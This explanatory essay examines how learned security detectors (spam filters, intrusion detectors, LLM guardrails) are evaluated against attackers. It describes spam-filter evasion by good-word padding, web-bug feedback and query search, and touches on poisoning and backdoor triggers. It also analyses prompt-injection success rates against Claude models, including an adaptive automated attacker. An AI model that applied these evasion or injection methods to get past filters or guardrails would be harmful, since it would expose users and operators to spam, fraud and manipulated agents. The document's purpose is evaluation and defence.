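# Are machine-learning security mechanisms tested well enough before organisations depend on them?

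## What a learned security mechanism is, and two ways to test it

A learned security mechanism is a program that blocks harmful input using a rule that a machine-learning algorithm has derived from examples. Engineers gather messages, files or network records, label each one harmful or harmless, and run an algorithm that finds a rule for telling them apart. The program then applies that rule to unlabelled inputs. Spam filters work this way, and so do many programs that look for malware, phishing sites and network break-ins. A newer kind is the guardrail, a model that developers place before or after a language model to block harmful or manipulated text. All of these can be called learned detectors.

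In the abstract of *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters*, a 2024 master's thesis at Hacettepe University in Ankara, Esra Hotoğlu wrote that machine-learning algorithms "have become increasingly important and remain largely untested". The abstract gives no source for this claim. Its next sentence is about deliberate attacks on such models, so Hotoğlu presumably meant that the algorithms remain largely untested against those attacks.

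The thesis's second chapter contradicts a literal reading of the remark, because it has a table of twelve earlier studies of attacks on spam filters. The chapter's complaint is narrower, that few researchers had attacked filters that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers), although many modern filters use it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), the paper based on the thesis, leaves "largely untested" out of its abstract. The phrase may have been cut because it seemed too strong or only to save space.

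The phrase is therefore weak evidence for anything, but the worry behind it is older and better argued. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an adversary could use knowledge of a spam filter's learning system to get past it, or could confuse an intrusion detector so badly that administrators would switch it off. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) asked how to evaluate such systems, and specifically how to determine whether one "satisfies requirements for secure learning". Imam, in *A Survey of Attacks Against Twitter Spam Detectors in an Adversarial Environment*, complained that most proposed machine-learning defences did not consider adversaries who target the defence itself.

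The main question for an organisation that depends on a detector is whether anyone seriously attacked that particular detector before criminals did. This is harder to establish than whether papers on the subject exist. Hotoğlu attacked six filters that she had trained herself on public collections of email. Such an experiment tests a way of building filters, but the filter on a company's mail server may work quite differently.

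### How a spam filter scores a message

Naive Bayes classifiers were among the first machine-learning models to succeed at filtering spam, according to the University of Idaho's *Lecture 11 AML in Spam Filtering,URL Detection,Cyber Physical Systems* (2023), and they are simple enough to work by hand. The program counts how often each word occurs in a pile of spam and in a pile of legitimate mail. Suppose that "refinance" occurs in 10% of the spam messages and in 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Its ratio is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20. To score a new message, the program takes the prior odds (the ratio of spam to legitimate mail before anyone looks at the words) and multiplies them by the ratio of every word in the message:

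odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ = P(word i | spam) ÷ P(word i | legitimate)

A message might contain three words with a ratio of 20 each, while every other word is neutral, with a ratio of 1. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds that the message is spam are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 to 1, a probability of just under 99.99%.

The rule is "naive" because it treats words within each pile as independent, when in fact the words of a sales pitch tend to appear together. The multiplication therefore counts much the same evidence several times and makes the odds too extreme. Operators accept this, and they also set a high bar for blocking, since most people would rather see an advertisement than lose a real letter. Suppose the bar is 99 to 1.

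The spammer can now add some ordinary words. A word that is twenty times as common in legitimate mail has a ratio of 1/20, so adding one lowers the odds from 8,000 to 400. A second lowers them to 20, which is below the threshold, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. The counts were all correct and the program multiplied the evidence as its designers intended, but the spammer had supplied part of that evidence.

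Newer filters are less transparent. The six models in Hotoğlu's thesis included an LSTM (a network that processes words in sequence), a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and distilBERT, a small language model that others had already trained on general text. Models like these respond to word order and context, and nobody can work out their scores by hand. But once trained, each is still a fixed function from a text to a score, so a patient sender can search for a text that the filter will let through.

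### The held-out test and the security test

Testers usually grade a filter with a held-out test, in which they keep back part of the labelled mail, train the filter on the rest, and count how many of the unused messages it sorts correctly. Hotoğlu trained on 80% of each collection and tested on 20%. For the SpamAssassin collection, a public archive of 2,400 spam and 6,954 legitimate emails, that left 480 spam and 1,391 legitimate messages for testing. A filter with 99% accuracy would make about 19 mistakes on those 1,871 messages. Those mistakes could all be missed spam, in which case 4% of the spam gets through, or they could all be legitimate messages sent to the junk folder, in which case no spam gets through. The accuracy is the same in both cases, so careful testers also give the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly blocks.

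A held-out test measures false positives well. Friends and colleagues don't study the filter before they write, so last year's legitimate mail is a fair guide to next year's. Last year's spam is a much less reliable guide to future spam. The test result carries over to new mail only if the new mail comes from the same distribution as the old, which statisticians call stationarity. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) that a model works when the test points come from the distribution of its training data, but that real inputs can be far more ambiguous.

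Ordinary drift already causes trouble, but Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an attacker who controls some of the training or evaluation data can also easily break stationarity on purpose. They called this broken assumption the crux of the whole problem. They model the attacker as a procedure that takes a set of data and the defender's classifier and returns a distribution of new data. Tomorrow's mail therefore depends on the filter, whereas the textbook setting assumes it doesn't.

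A security test measures how a detector holds up against someone who is trying to defeat it, and a little notation shows how far the result can lie from the held-out figure. Write f for the filter and x for a spam message. Let A(x) be the set of all versions of x that the spammer could write and that would still sell the goods, including x itself. Then:

miss rate in a held-out test = share of spam messages x for which f(x) = legitimate

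evasion rate = share of spam messages x for which some x′ in A(x) gives f(x′) = legitimate

A spammer can always send a message unchanged, so on the same messages the evasion rate can never be lower than the miss rate, but it can be as high as 100%. A filter that misses 1% of old spam may have an evasion rate of 2% or 98%, and the operator can't tell which from the held-out result. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Hotoğlu cites, small changes to characters reduced accuracy on a collection of Enron emails from 99% to 40%.

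A security test still needs a held-out test alongside it. A filter that blocks every message has an evasion rate of zero, but it is unusable because it also blocks legitimate ones.

Figures from live services belong to neither type. Hotoğlu repeats a claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and a similar one for Yahoo. Live mail includes messages from people who are trying to get through, so the figure is better evidence about hostile senders than a result from an old archive can be. But someone has to decide which messages were spam before calculating the percentage, and a message disguised well enough to fool both the provider and the recipient isn't counted as spam.

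### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a trained detector lets it through. Adding the two words in the example above is evasion, and so is writing "Viagra" as "V1agra".

Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the detector learns the wrong thing. Barreno and colleagues gave an example in 2010. Some weeks before sending the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", a spammer sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that only records which words occur can't distinguish between them. If the operator retrains the filter on the harmless message, labelled as legitimate, the filter becomes more likely to accept the sales pitch.

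The attacker must get their own messages into the training data, which is often easier than it sounds. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, explained on its research site, Securelist, that it trains a model on message headers from consenting customers, using its anti-spam engine's verdicts as labels. Anyone who sends mail to one of these customers therefore contributes slightly to the training set. A small contribution may be enough, since Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

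Some attackers tamper with the model before the operator receives it. They can train in a backdoor, an exception that makes the filter pass spam containing a secret trigger while it treats ordinary mail normally. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (Roychoudhury and Veldanda, 2023) designs backdoors for spam filters to show the risk in the supply chain for ready-made models. A held-out test will hardly ever find a backdoor, because the old mail it uses doesn't contain the trigger.

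People who work on spam have used "poisoning" more loosely. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) uses it for adding random words to spam, which is evasion as defined here. This is also poisoning if the filter later trains on the message. Older claims about whether filters suffer from poisoning may therefore be about evasion.

What a test proves depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Most spammers want their own mail to get through, but some attackers want legitimate users blocked. Barreno and colleagues imagined a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The threat model must also specify whether the attacker can influence the training data, how much of it, and whether he can choose the labels. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker, as is customary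 in computer security.

A white-box attacker can see inside the model, so a white-box spammer could read every word's ratio and pick the most useful words. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. According to an article on 150sec, real spammers worked in the black-box setting, and their early attempts were largely guesswork because they never learned which messages had arrived. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006, however, that anyone with access to a publicly available classifier can try inputs until it accepts one, then use that input wherever the same classifier is in use. A spammer could do this with a free account at the target's mail provider. Barreno and colleagues added that a few well-chosen probes may be enough for someone who knows which learning algorithm the defender uses.

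Testers should also say whether their attacks respond to the defence. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the defence under test, such as a file of a thousand misspelt spam messages that a laboratory runs through every filter it examines. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against a particular defence, for example by sending a message, looking at the verdict, changing a word and trying again. This distinction is separate from the one between white-box and black-box attacks. If a researcher uses full access to one filter to write a set of attack messages, and a colleague then tries the same messages on a different filter, the colleague is running a static attack.

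### Detectors other than spam filters

The same terms apply to the other learned detectors, but what the attacker must leave intact differs. A spammer can change a great deal, since people can read badly mangled sentences. A virus author has less freedom because the program must still run and do its damage, though he can add harmless material to the file in the hope of changing the malware detector's score. Phishing detectors examine web addresses and pages, and the phisher can alter both as long as the victim still takes the page for her bank's.

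Intrusion detectors examine network traffic for signs of a break-in. Barreno and colleagues explained in 2006 that researchers had turned to machine learning because the rules experts wrote by hand often missed new kinds of intrusion. A detector that trains on live traffic can adjust to new conditions, but this also gives an intruder a chance to gradually change what the detector treats as normal.

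To get past a guardrail, an attacker must reword a forbidden request so that the guardrail model passes it and the language model behind it still understands it well enough to produce what he wants. A tester who counts only what gets past the guardrail will overstate the danger, because some reworded requests will also confuse the language model and be of no use to the attacker.

### Four questions for judging a test

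Security tests differ so much in method that their headline numbers are seldom comparable. To judge what a test is worth, it helps to know which attacker the testers assumed, whether that attacker adapts, whether the testers attacked the whole system or only the model, and whether anyone repeats the test when the model or the attacks change.

A statement such as "the filter resists 95% of attacks" means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can do. Hotoğlu assumed a black-box attacker who could alter only the test messages, so the thesis provides evidence about evasion but not poisoning. The counting rule matters almost as much. The attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed, and the two can differ greatly. If a spammer sends a hundred variants of one advertisement and only one arrives, the success rate is 1% by attempts but 100%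 by goals, which is the measure that matters to the spammer.

Adaptation matters because a fixed list of attacks loses its value as a test once defenders have seen it. A developer can add the list to the training data, perhaps without meaning to, and the filter will then pass the test even if it would miss a new variation. An attacker who keeps changing his messages in response to what the filter blocks is much harder to prepare for, and is much more like the attackers the operator worries about.

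Testing a model alone, rather than the whole system, can make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. Hotoğlu removed numbers and hyperlinks from the emails before training, reasoning that they often add little to spam detection. That is reasonable for a study of language models, but a working mail service can inspect the links. According to TechBeacon's *Adversarial machine learning*, production anti-spam engines also combine the scores of several algorithms, so a message that gets past one model may still be blocked. In such cases, testing the model alone overstates the danger. But it can understate the danger if it leaves out the parser, the software that turns a message into words or other features for the model to score. Virus Bulletin's *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) discusses how spammers stop the parser from reading a message. If the sales pitch is in a picture,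 a parser that only extracts text gives even an excellent model nothing to score. In the TechBeacon article, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, advised companies to keep their own attack team, even a small one, and to "look at the system level".

Learned security mechanisms need repeated testing because they keep changing. Much of *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) covers spammers' tactics and dataset shift, in which real mail gradually becomes less like the mail in the training set. Operators retrain their filters to keep up, and each retraining produces a new function from messages to scores. Barreno and colleagues (2010) described evaluation as a continual process in which the defender identifies possible classes of attack, measures how well the system resists them, strengthens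 it and starts again. If a filter is retrained every night but seriously tested against attacks only once a year, 364 of that year's 365 versions go untested. Most versions will differ very little from the one before, but the operator can't tell which ones differ more unless the test is easy enough to repeat.

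## What theory says a test can and cannot prove

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and their scheme works well as a checklist for deciding which attacks to try on a detector. The influence axis separates causative attacks, such as poisoning, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, which exploit mistakes the finished detector already makes. The security-violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get harmful input through, from availability attacks, which disrupt normal service, usually by making the detector block legitimate input. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks, for which any of a wide class of inputs will do.

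The axes are independent, so two choices on each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of attack, and each kind suggests a test. For a spam filter, the list might look like this:

| Influence | Violation | Specificity | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Train the filter on harmless mail that shares its words with one planned advertisement, then send the advertisement |
| Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Do the same for an advertisement with many variants, and see whether any variant gets through |
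| Causative | Availability | Targeted | Train on spam that contains the likely words of one expected letter, then see whether the filter blocks the letter |
| Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | Train on spam stuffed with ordinary words, then count how much legitimate mail the filter blocks |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Disguise one chosen advertisement |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Disguise any of a large stock of advertisements |
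| Exploratory | Availability | Targeted | Flood one chosen inbox |
| Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | Flood any of several inboxes |

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third kind of violation, privacy, which brings the list of attack types to twelve. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the detector's responses to infer confidential information from the training data.

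A checklist like this shows what a study has left out. Hotoğlu's thesis fills only two of the eight rows, both for exploratory integrity attacks. Huang and colleagues observed that known attacks on deployed spam filters tend to be of this kind, but attacks in the other rows can be dangerous too. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) used the taxonomy to look for attacks that researchers had neglected and chose causative availability. One of the resulting attacks on the SpamBayes filter kept chosen emails from their recipients 90% of the time.

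A test that fills in every row can still miss attacks, because each row covers an unlimited number of them and some are slow. Huang and colleagues described an intruder who adds junk traffic to a network while a detector is learning what normal traffic looks like, increasing the amount by a fixed percentage each week. When the junk traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector's miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks to raise the miss rate as much but was harder to notice. A tester can't find this attack without letting the detector retrain.

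Huang and colleagues also described the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to corrupt the data, possibly knowing the defender's choice. A test with static attacks reverses this order, because the attacks are chosen before the algorithm.

### How many queries an evasion takes

A black-box attacker has to learn about a filter by sending it messages. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) how many messages this takes. Their results concern linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of an input and block it if the total is above a threshold. The naive Bayes filter described earlier is linear because taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition. A word with a ratio of 20 adds about 3 to the total, and one with a ratio of 1/20 subtracts about 3.

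A spammer can easily get a friendly letter past a filter, but he wants an accepted message that differs as little as possible from his advertisement. Lowd and Meek gave a procedure for finding one that needs at most twice the smallest possible number of changes, provided that features are either present or absent, as words are, and every change counts equally. The spammer starts with a message that the filter accepts and lists its differences from the advertisement. He undoes one difference at a time, keeping each reversal only if the filter still accepts the message. When he can undo no more, he tries replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one. He stops when neither kind of step works. The bound holds because one of those steps would still work if some other acceptable message had fewer than half as many changes.

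The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, whereas trying every combination of words would take exponentially many. It can still be large. With 20 differences left and 10,000 words to choose from, one full round of two-for-one swaps takes up to 1.9 million queries, which a mail provider might well notice. Features that vary continuously are easier to attack because the attacker can locate the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval. Each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries, and he can get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades detection.

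Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, has one blocked and one accepted message to start from, and can construct any combination of features. They also assumed that the filter stays the same and gives a verdict on every query. An operator can break these last two assumptions by limiting queries, hiding verdicts or retraining the filter. The result also doesn't cover deep networks, which aren't linear.

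Limiting an attacker to black-box access does little to protect a simple filter. The theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's work, and a lucky or well-informed attacker may need far fewer queries, as Lowd and Meek's good-word experiments of the same year also suggest. A tester whose thousand queries all fail therefore hasn't shown that evasion takes a lot of work.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

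Suppose testers make 300 attempts to defeat a detector and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. If p were higher, all 300 would fail less than one time in twenty, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%.

A persistent attacker may not mind a rate of 1%. His chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

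1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, testers would need to see about 5,840 independent attempts fail in a row.

These figures hold only for attacks from the same source as those in the test. If the 300 attempts were all misspellings of drug names, the operator has learned nothing about advertisements hidden in pictures. The figures also assume that attempts are independent, and published results on prompt injection suggest that this assumption can fail. In prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts the attack success rate against the company's model Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for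 one attempt and around 5–6% after 100. For 100 independent attempts, the formula predicts 9.5%.

According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the security firm Gray Swan ran the test on 19 scenarios and estimated the probability that an attacker finds at least one successful attack within a given number of attempts. For Opus 4.7, the estimate for 100 attempts was 6.0% when the model reasoned at length before answering and 4.8% when it did not.

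Rounding could explain some or all of the gap. If "roughly 0.1%" was really 0.06%, the formula gives 5.8% and the gap disappears. But the gap could also arise because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks never succeed in 18 of the 19 scenarios and succeed 1.9% of the time in the remaining one, the average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 85% chance of success in the weak scenario and still no chance in the others, for an average of 4.5%.

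Older figures from Gray Swan's benchmark show the unevenness much more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, a difference too large for rounding to explain. The newer figures for Claude Opus 5 in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independence would give 3.0%. An average can hide a few goals that attackers reach quickly among many they hardly ever reach, and an operator would want to know which goals those are.

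Judging by the system card, the 100 attempts against Opus 4.7 were strong but static attacks, although Anthropic's article on containment calls them "adaptive". Gray Swan chose them from an existing pool because they had worked on several models, and the card says they came from work against earlier models. The card also reports on an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained to refine its attempts. In 40 coding scenarios, with Opus 4.7 reasoning at length, this attacker succeeded 2.34% of the time with one attempt and reached 60% of its goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut those figures to 0.43% and 25%. The static attacks were tested on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, but it would be rash to infer the adaptive attacker's results from the static ones.

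Even a statement that the attacker had 100 attempts can mislead. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported successes as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. That rate was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, but the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds could be many times higher.

### Guarantees that cover every small change

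For some detectors, a tester can do better than sampling attacks and obtain a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, called certified robustness. A well-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The operator makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all the copies and adopts the most common verdict.

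Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common verdict and pB the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, then pA can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and pB can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The verdict can't change until the two meet, which gives a safe radius of:

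R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker could alter a hundred pixels by just under 0.064 each, in any pattern, and the verdict would stay the same.

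The operator has to estimate pA from samples, so the certificate also has a confidence level. If 300 noisy copies are all classified the same way, then by the same calculation as for the failed attacks, pA is at least 99% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.16 for σ = 0.5. The calculation assumes independent samples from one source, which is a safe assumption here because the operator generates the noise.

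Spammers and virus authors have no reason to keep their changes small. If a filter represents a message by its word counts, adding two new words moves the message a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The two friendly words that got the "refinance" message past the filter in the earlier example would therefore take it outside both of these radii. More noise allows a larger radius but obscures the words the filter relies on. Fractional noise also makes little sense for words, and a program with randomly altered bytes may not run.

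Researchers have adapted smoothing to such data by deleting or replacing words or bytes at random, which lets them certify a number of edits instead of a distance. A spammer can still exceed that number by adding a page of text, and a virus author can do so by appending megabytes of harmless material. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so if the filter already accepts a piece of spam, it is certified to accept slightly edited versions as well.

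### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that nobody can make AI "completely unassailable using conventional security models". A Help Net Security news report made a stronger claim in its title, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. If he had proved that literal claim, a security test could only measure how long a guardrail takes to fail.

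Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that deems some prompts unacceptable, and assumes at first that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. His theorem is that for every checker there is some true statement it will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers.

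The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is an unacceptable prompt. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose a program searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some x, and then outputs that x. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits. If it ever output x, the statement would be false, because a program shorter than n bits would have output x. The search therefore never ends, and the checker never accepts any of these true statements.

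Vassilev's proof doesn't support his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output x, but a guardrail only has to determine whether x is harmful. Vassilev also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy, by his own definition, "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof never produces a harmful prompt that gets through. A guardrail can satisfy his premises and still let no unapproved prompt through, either by refusing everything or by accepting only a hundred approved questions, which might be quite useful at a bank.

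Real systems limit the length of a prompt, and Vassilev gives another theorem for that case. Its proof requires n to be larger than the length of the searching program in bits, but small enough that at least one prompt can't be output by any program of n bits or fewer. Suppose the system accepts a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). At Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompt has 32 million bits. A program can contain the prompt and print it, so n can't be much more than 32 million. But the searching program must be able to list the prompts that the policy blocks, which seems to mean that it must contain the guardrail. A guardrail model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each occupies 16 billion bits, so no value of n meets both requirements unless someone can compress the model several hundredfold.

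Vassilev's practical argument is better, and it doesn't depend on Gödel. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and a filter may not be able to tell which from the text. There are also so many possible long prompts that, as he says, there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. His advice is sensible whether or not the theorem applies. He recommends continuously searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails whenever one is found. According to Help Net Security, he also wants operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, and he aims to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

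Direct replies to the proof are hard to find, but some related work addresses a similar question with premises closer to the problem. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) asked when a guard that inspects a language model's output can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. They proved that if the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

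*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar theorem about guardrails for programs that AI agents run. It also shows that no finite blacklist can catch every program with a given dangerous behaviour, since infinitely many programs behave the same way. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that, for a finite set of prompts, a defence that leaves safe prompts alone and rewrites every unsafe prompt into a safe one must turn at least two different prompts into the same text. This need not be a problem for an operator willing to replace every harmful request with the same harmless sentence.

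Amer and colleagues stress that their theorems set no positive lower bound on a guardrail's average error. A guardrail could misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely fail in practice if ordinary users almost never produce those texts, although an attacker would look for them. Amer and colleagues also point out that exact enforcement is possible when outputs have a bounded length, or when a monitor can see and stop each action a program takes and the policy names the harmful actions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) classes such restrictions as changing the question. That is true, but an operator may well prefer a restricted policy that can be enforced exactly. For policies about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend a requirement that specifies a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the adversary. A security test can at least provide evidence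 on whether a guardrail meets such a requirement.

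## Laboratory attacks on spam filters

In the early 2000s, people who built spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could beat a Bayesian filter by padding their messages with innocent words. Paul Graham, who had made Bayesian filters popular the year before, reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that such tricks weren't working and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He argued that a spammer would need words that occur unusually often in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, and that these differ from person to person.

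Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that vendors' opinions on whether the trick worked tended to match the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it did, while Process Software, whose product was Bayesian, thought it had little effect. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, wrote that Bayesian filters had become less prominent partly because of "real and imagined vulnerabilities".

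In the earlier "refinance" example, the spammer got a message with odds of 8,000 to 1 past the filter by adding two words with a ratio of 1/20. If Graham is right, a stranger will struggle to find words as good as that. But weaker words also work if there are enough of them. Six words with a ratio of 1/5, for example, change the odds to:

8,000 × (1/5)⁶ = 8,000 ÷ 15,625 ≈ 0.51

This is a probability of about 34%, so the message passes even if the filter blocks every message more likely than not to be spam. If the filter blocks only at odds above 99 to 1, as in the earlier example, three words are enough. An operator who raises the threshold to protect legitimate mail also makes the filter easier to evade.

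### Guessing which words to add

At a 2004 MIT conference, Graham-Cumming reported an attack on POPFile, the Bayesian filter he worked on. He added random words to a short spam message without feedback from the filter, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a different result the same year with another filter, SpamBayes, which classifies messages as spam, ham (legitimate) or unsure. They trained it on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. They then made 1,000 versions of one short advertisement for anti-spyware software for each number of added words. When they added 100 random dictionary words, SpamBayes classified 978 of the 1,000 versions as unsure and none as ham. With 100 common English words, it classified 943 as ham.

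With only 50 common words, SpamBayes classified 984 versions as "unsure" and accepted none. Graham-Cumming's review nevertheless gives 50 as the number needed to get past SpamBayes, which is correct only if "unsure" counts as a success for the spammer. That depends on the mail program, because some put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox.

Wittel and Wu tried the same messages on a third filter, CRM114, which caught every one. They had trained CRM114 only on its own mistakes, as its documentation recommends, but SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages, so the experiment can't show whether CRM114 did better because of its algorithm or its training. It also used only one advertisement, and Graham-Cumming reports another criticism, that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. The weakness also appeared outside the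 laboratory. Valin (2004), in *Some samples that fool spambayes*, complained to SpamBayes's developers that one spammer's messages always got through because they ended with lots of innocent words.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* used much more data to test whether spammers could get past a filter by guessing which words to add. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but learns its weights differently. They calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words worked better, but a spammer would have needed at least 845 of them.

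Words that were common in other kinds of writing but rare in spam worked much better. With the right list for each filter, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. The 112 words came from comparing spam with 1987 Reuters news articles. This is a good answer to Graham's argument when many people share a filter, since the spammer only needs words that look innocent for the whole group. The spammer still needs to know something about the filter, because the Reuters list was the best of four for naive Bayes but the worst for maximum entropy, where it would have taken 735 words.

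### Learning the words from the filter

A spammer who can find out which messages arrive can use that information to learn how to evade the filter. In another experiment from 2004, Graham-Cumming put random words in each message, along with a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to learn which words helped. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

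The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". The mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* offers the guess that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Its author added that their own filter would not treat either word as a sign of legitimate mail. The post also describes an easier trick, in which the spammer replies to a message the victim has posted on a public mailing list and quotes it in full. The victim's own words then get the spam through the filter, but the spammer has to prepare each reply individually.

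Graham-Cumming pointed out that users can stop the web-bug attack by disabling remote images. This protects a personal filter, but not a shared one that the spammer can test from his own account. Wittel and Wu thought the attack took too much effort to use on one person but might be useful against a large group sharing one filter.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assumed an attacker who knows everything about a naive Bayes filter and wants to get past it as cheaply as possible. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer and lowers its log odds by some amount. His problem is to:

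minimise the total cost of the changes, provided that their total effect on the log odds is at least the gap between the message's score and the threshold

In the "refinance" example, the gap is ln 8,000 ≈ 9.0 if the threshold is even odds, and each word with a ratio of 1/5 contributes ln 5 ≈ 1.6, so the spammer needs six words. If each one makes the advertisement harder to read and so lowers its value to him by 1, he will add them only if a delivered message would otherwise be worth more than 6 to him. If not, he will send the advertisement unchanged.

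Dalvi and colleagues then let the filter respond to this strategy. They reported that in spam experiments such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But the spammer in their model assumes that the filter hasn't been adjusted to counter him, and for the most part each side makes only one move. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic because the attacker knows everything about the original filter and nothing about its adjustments.

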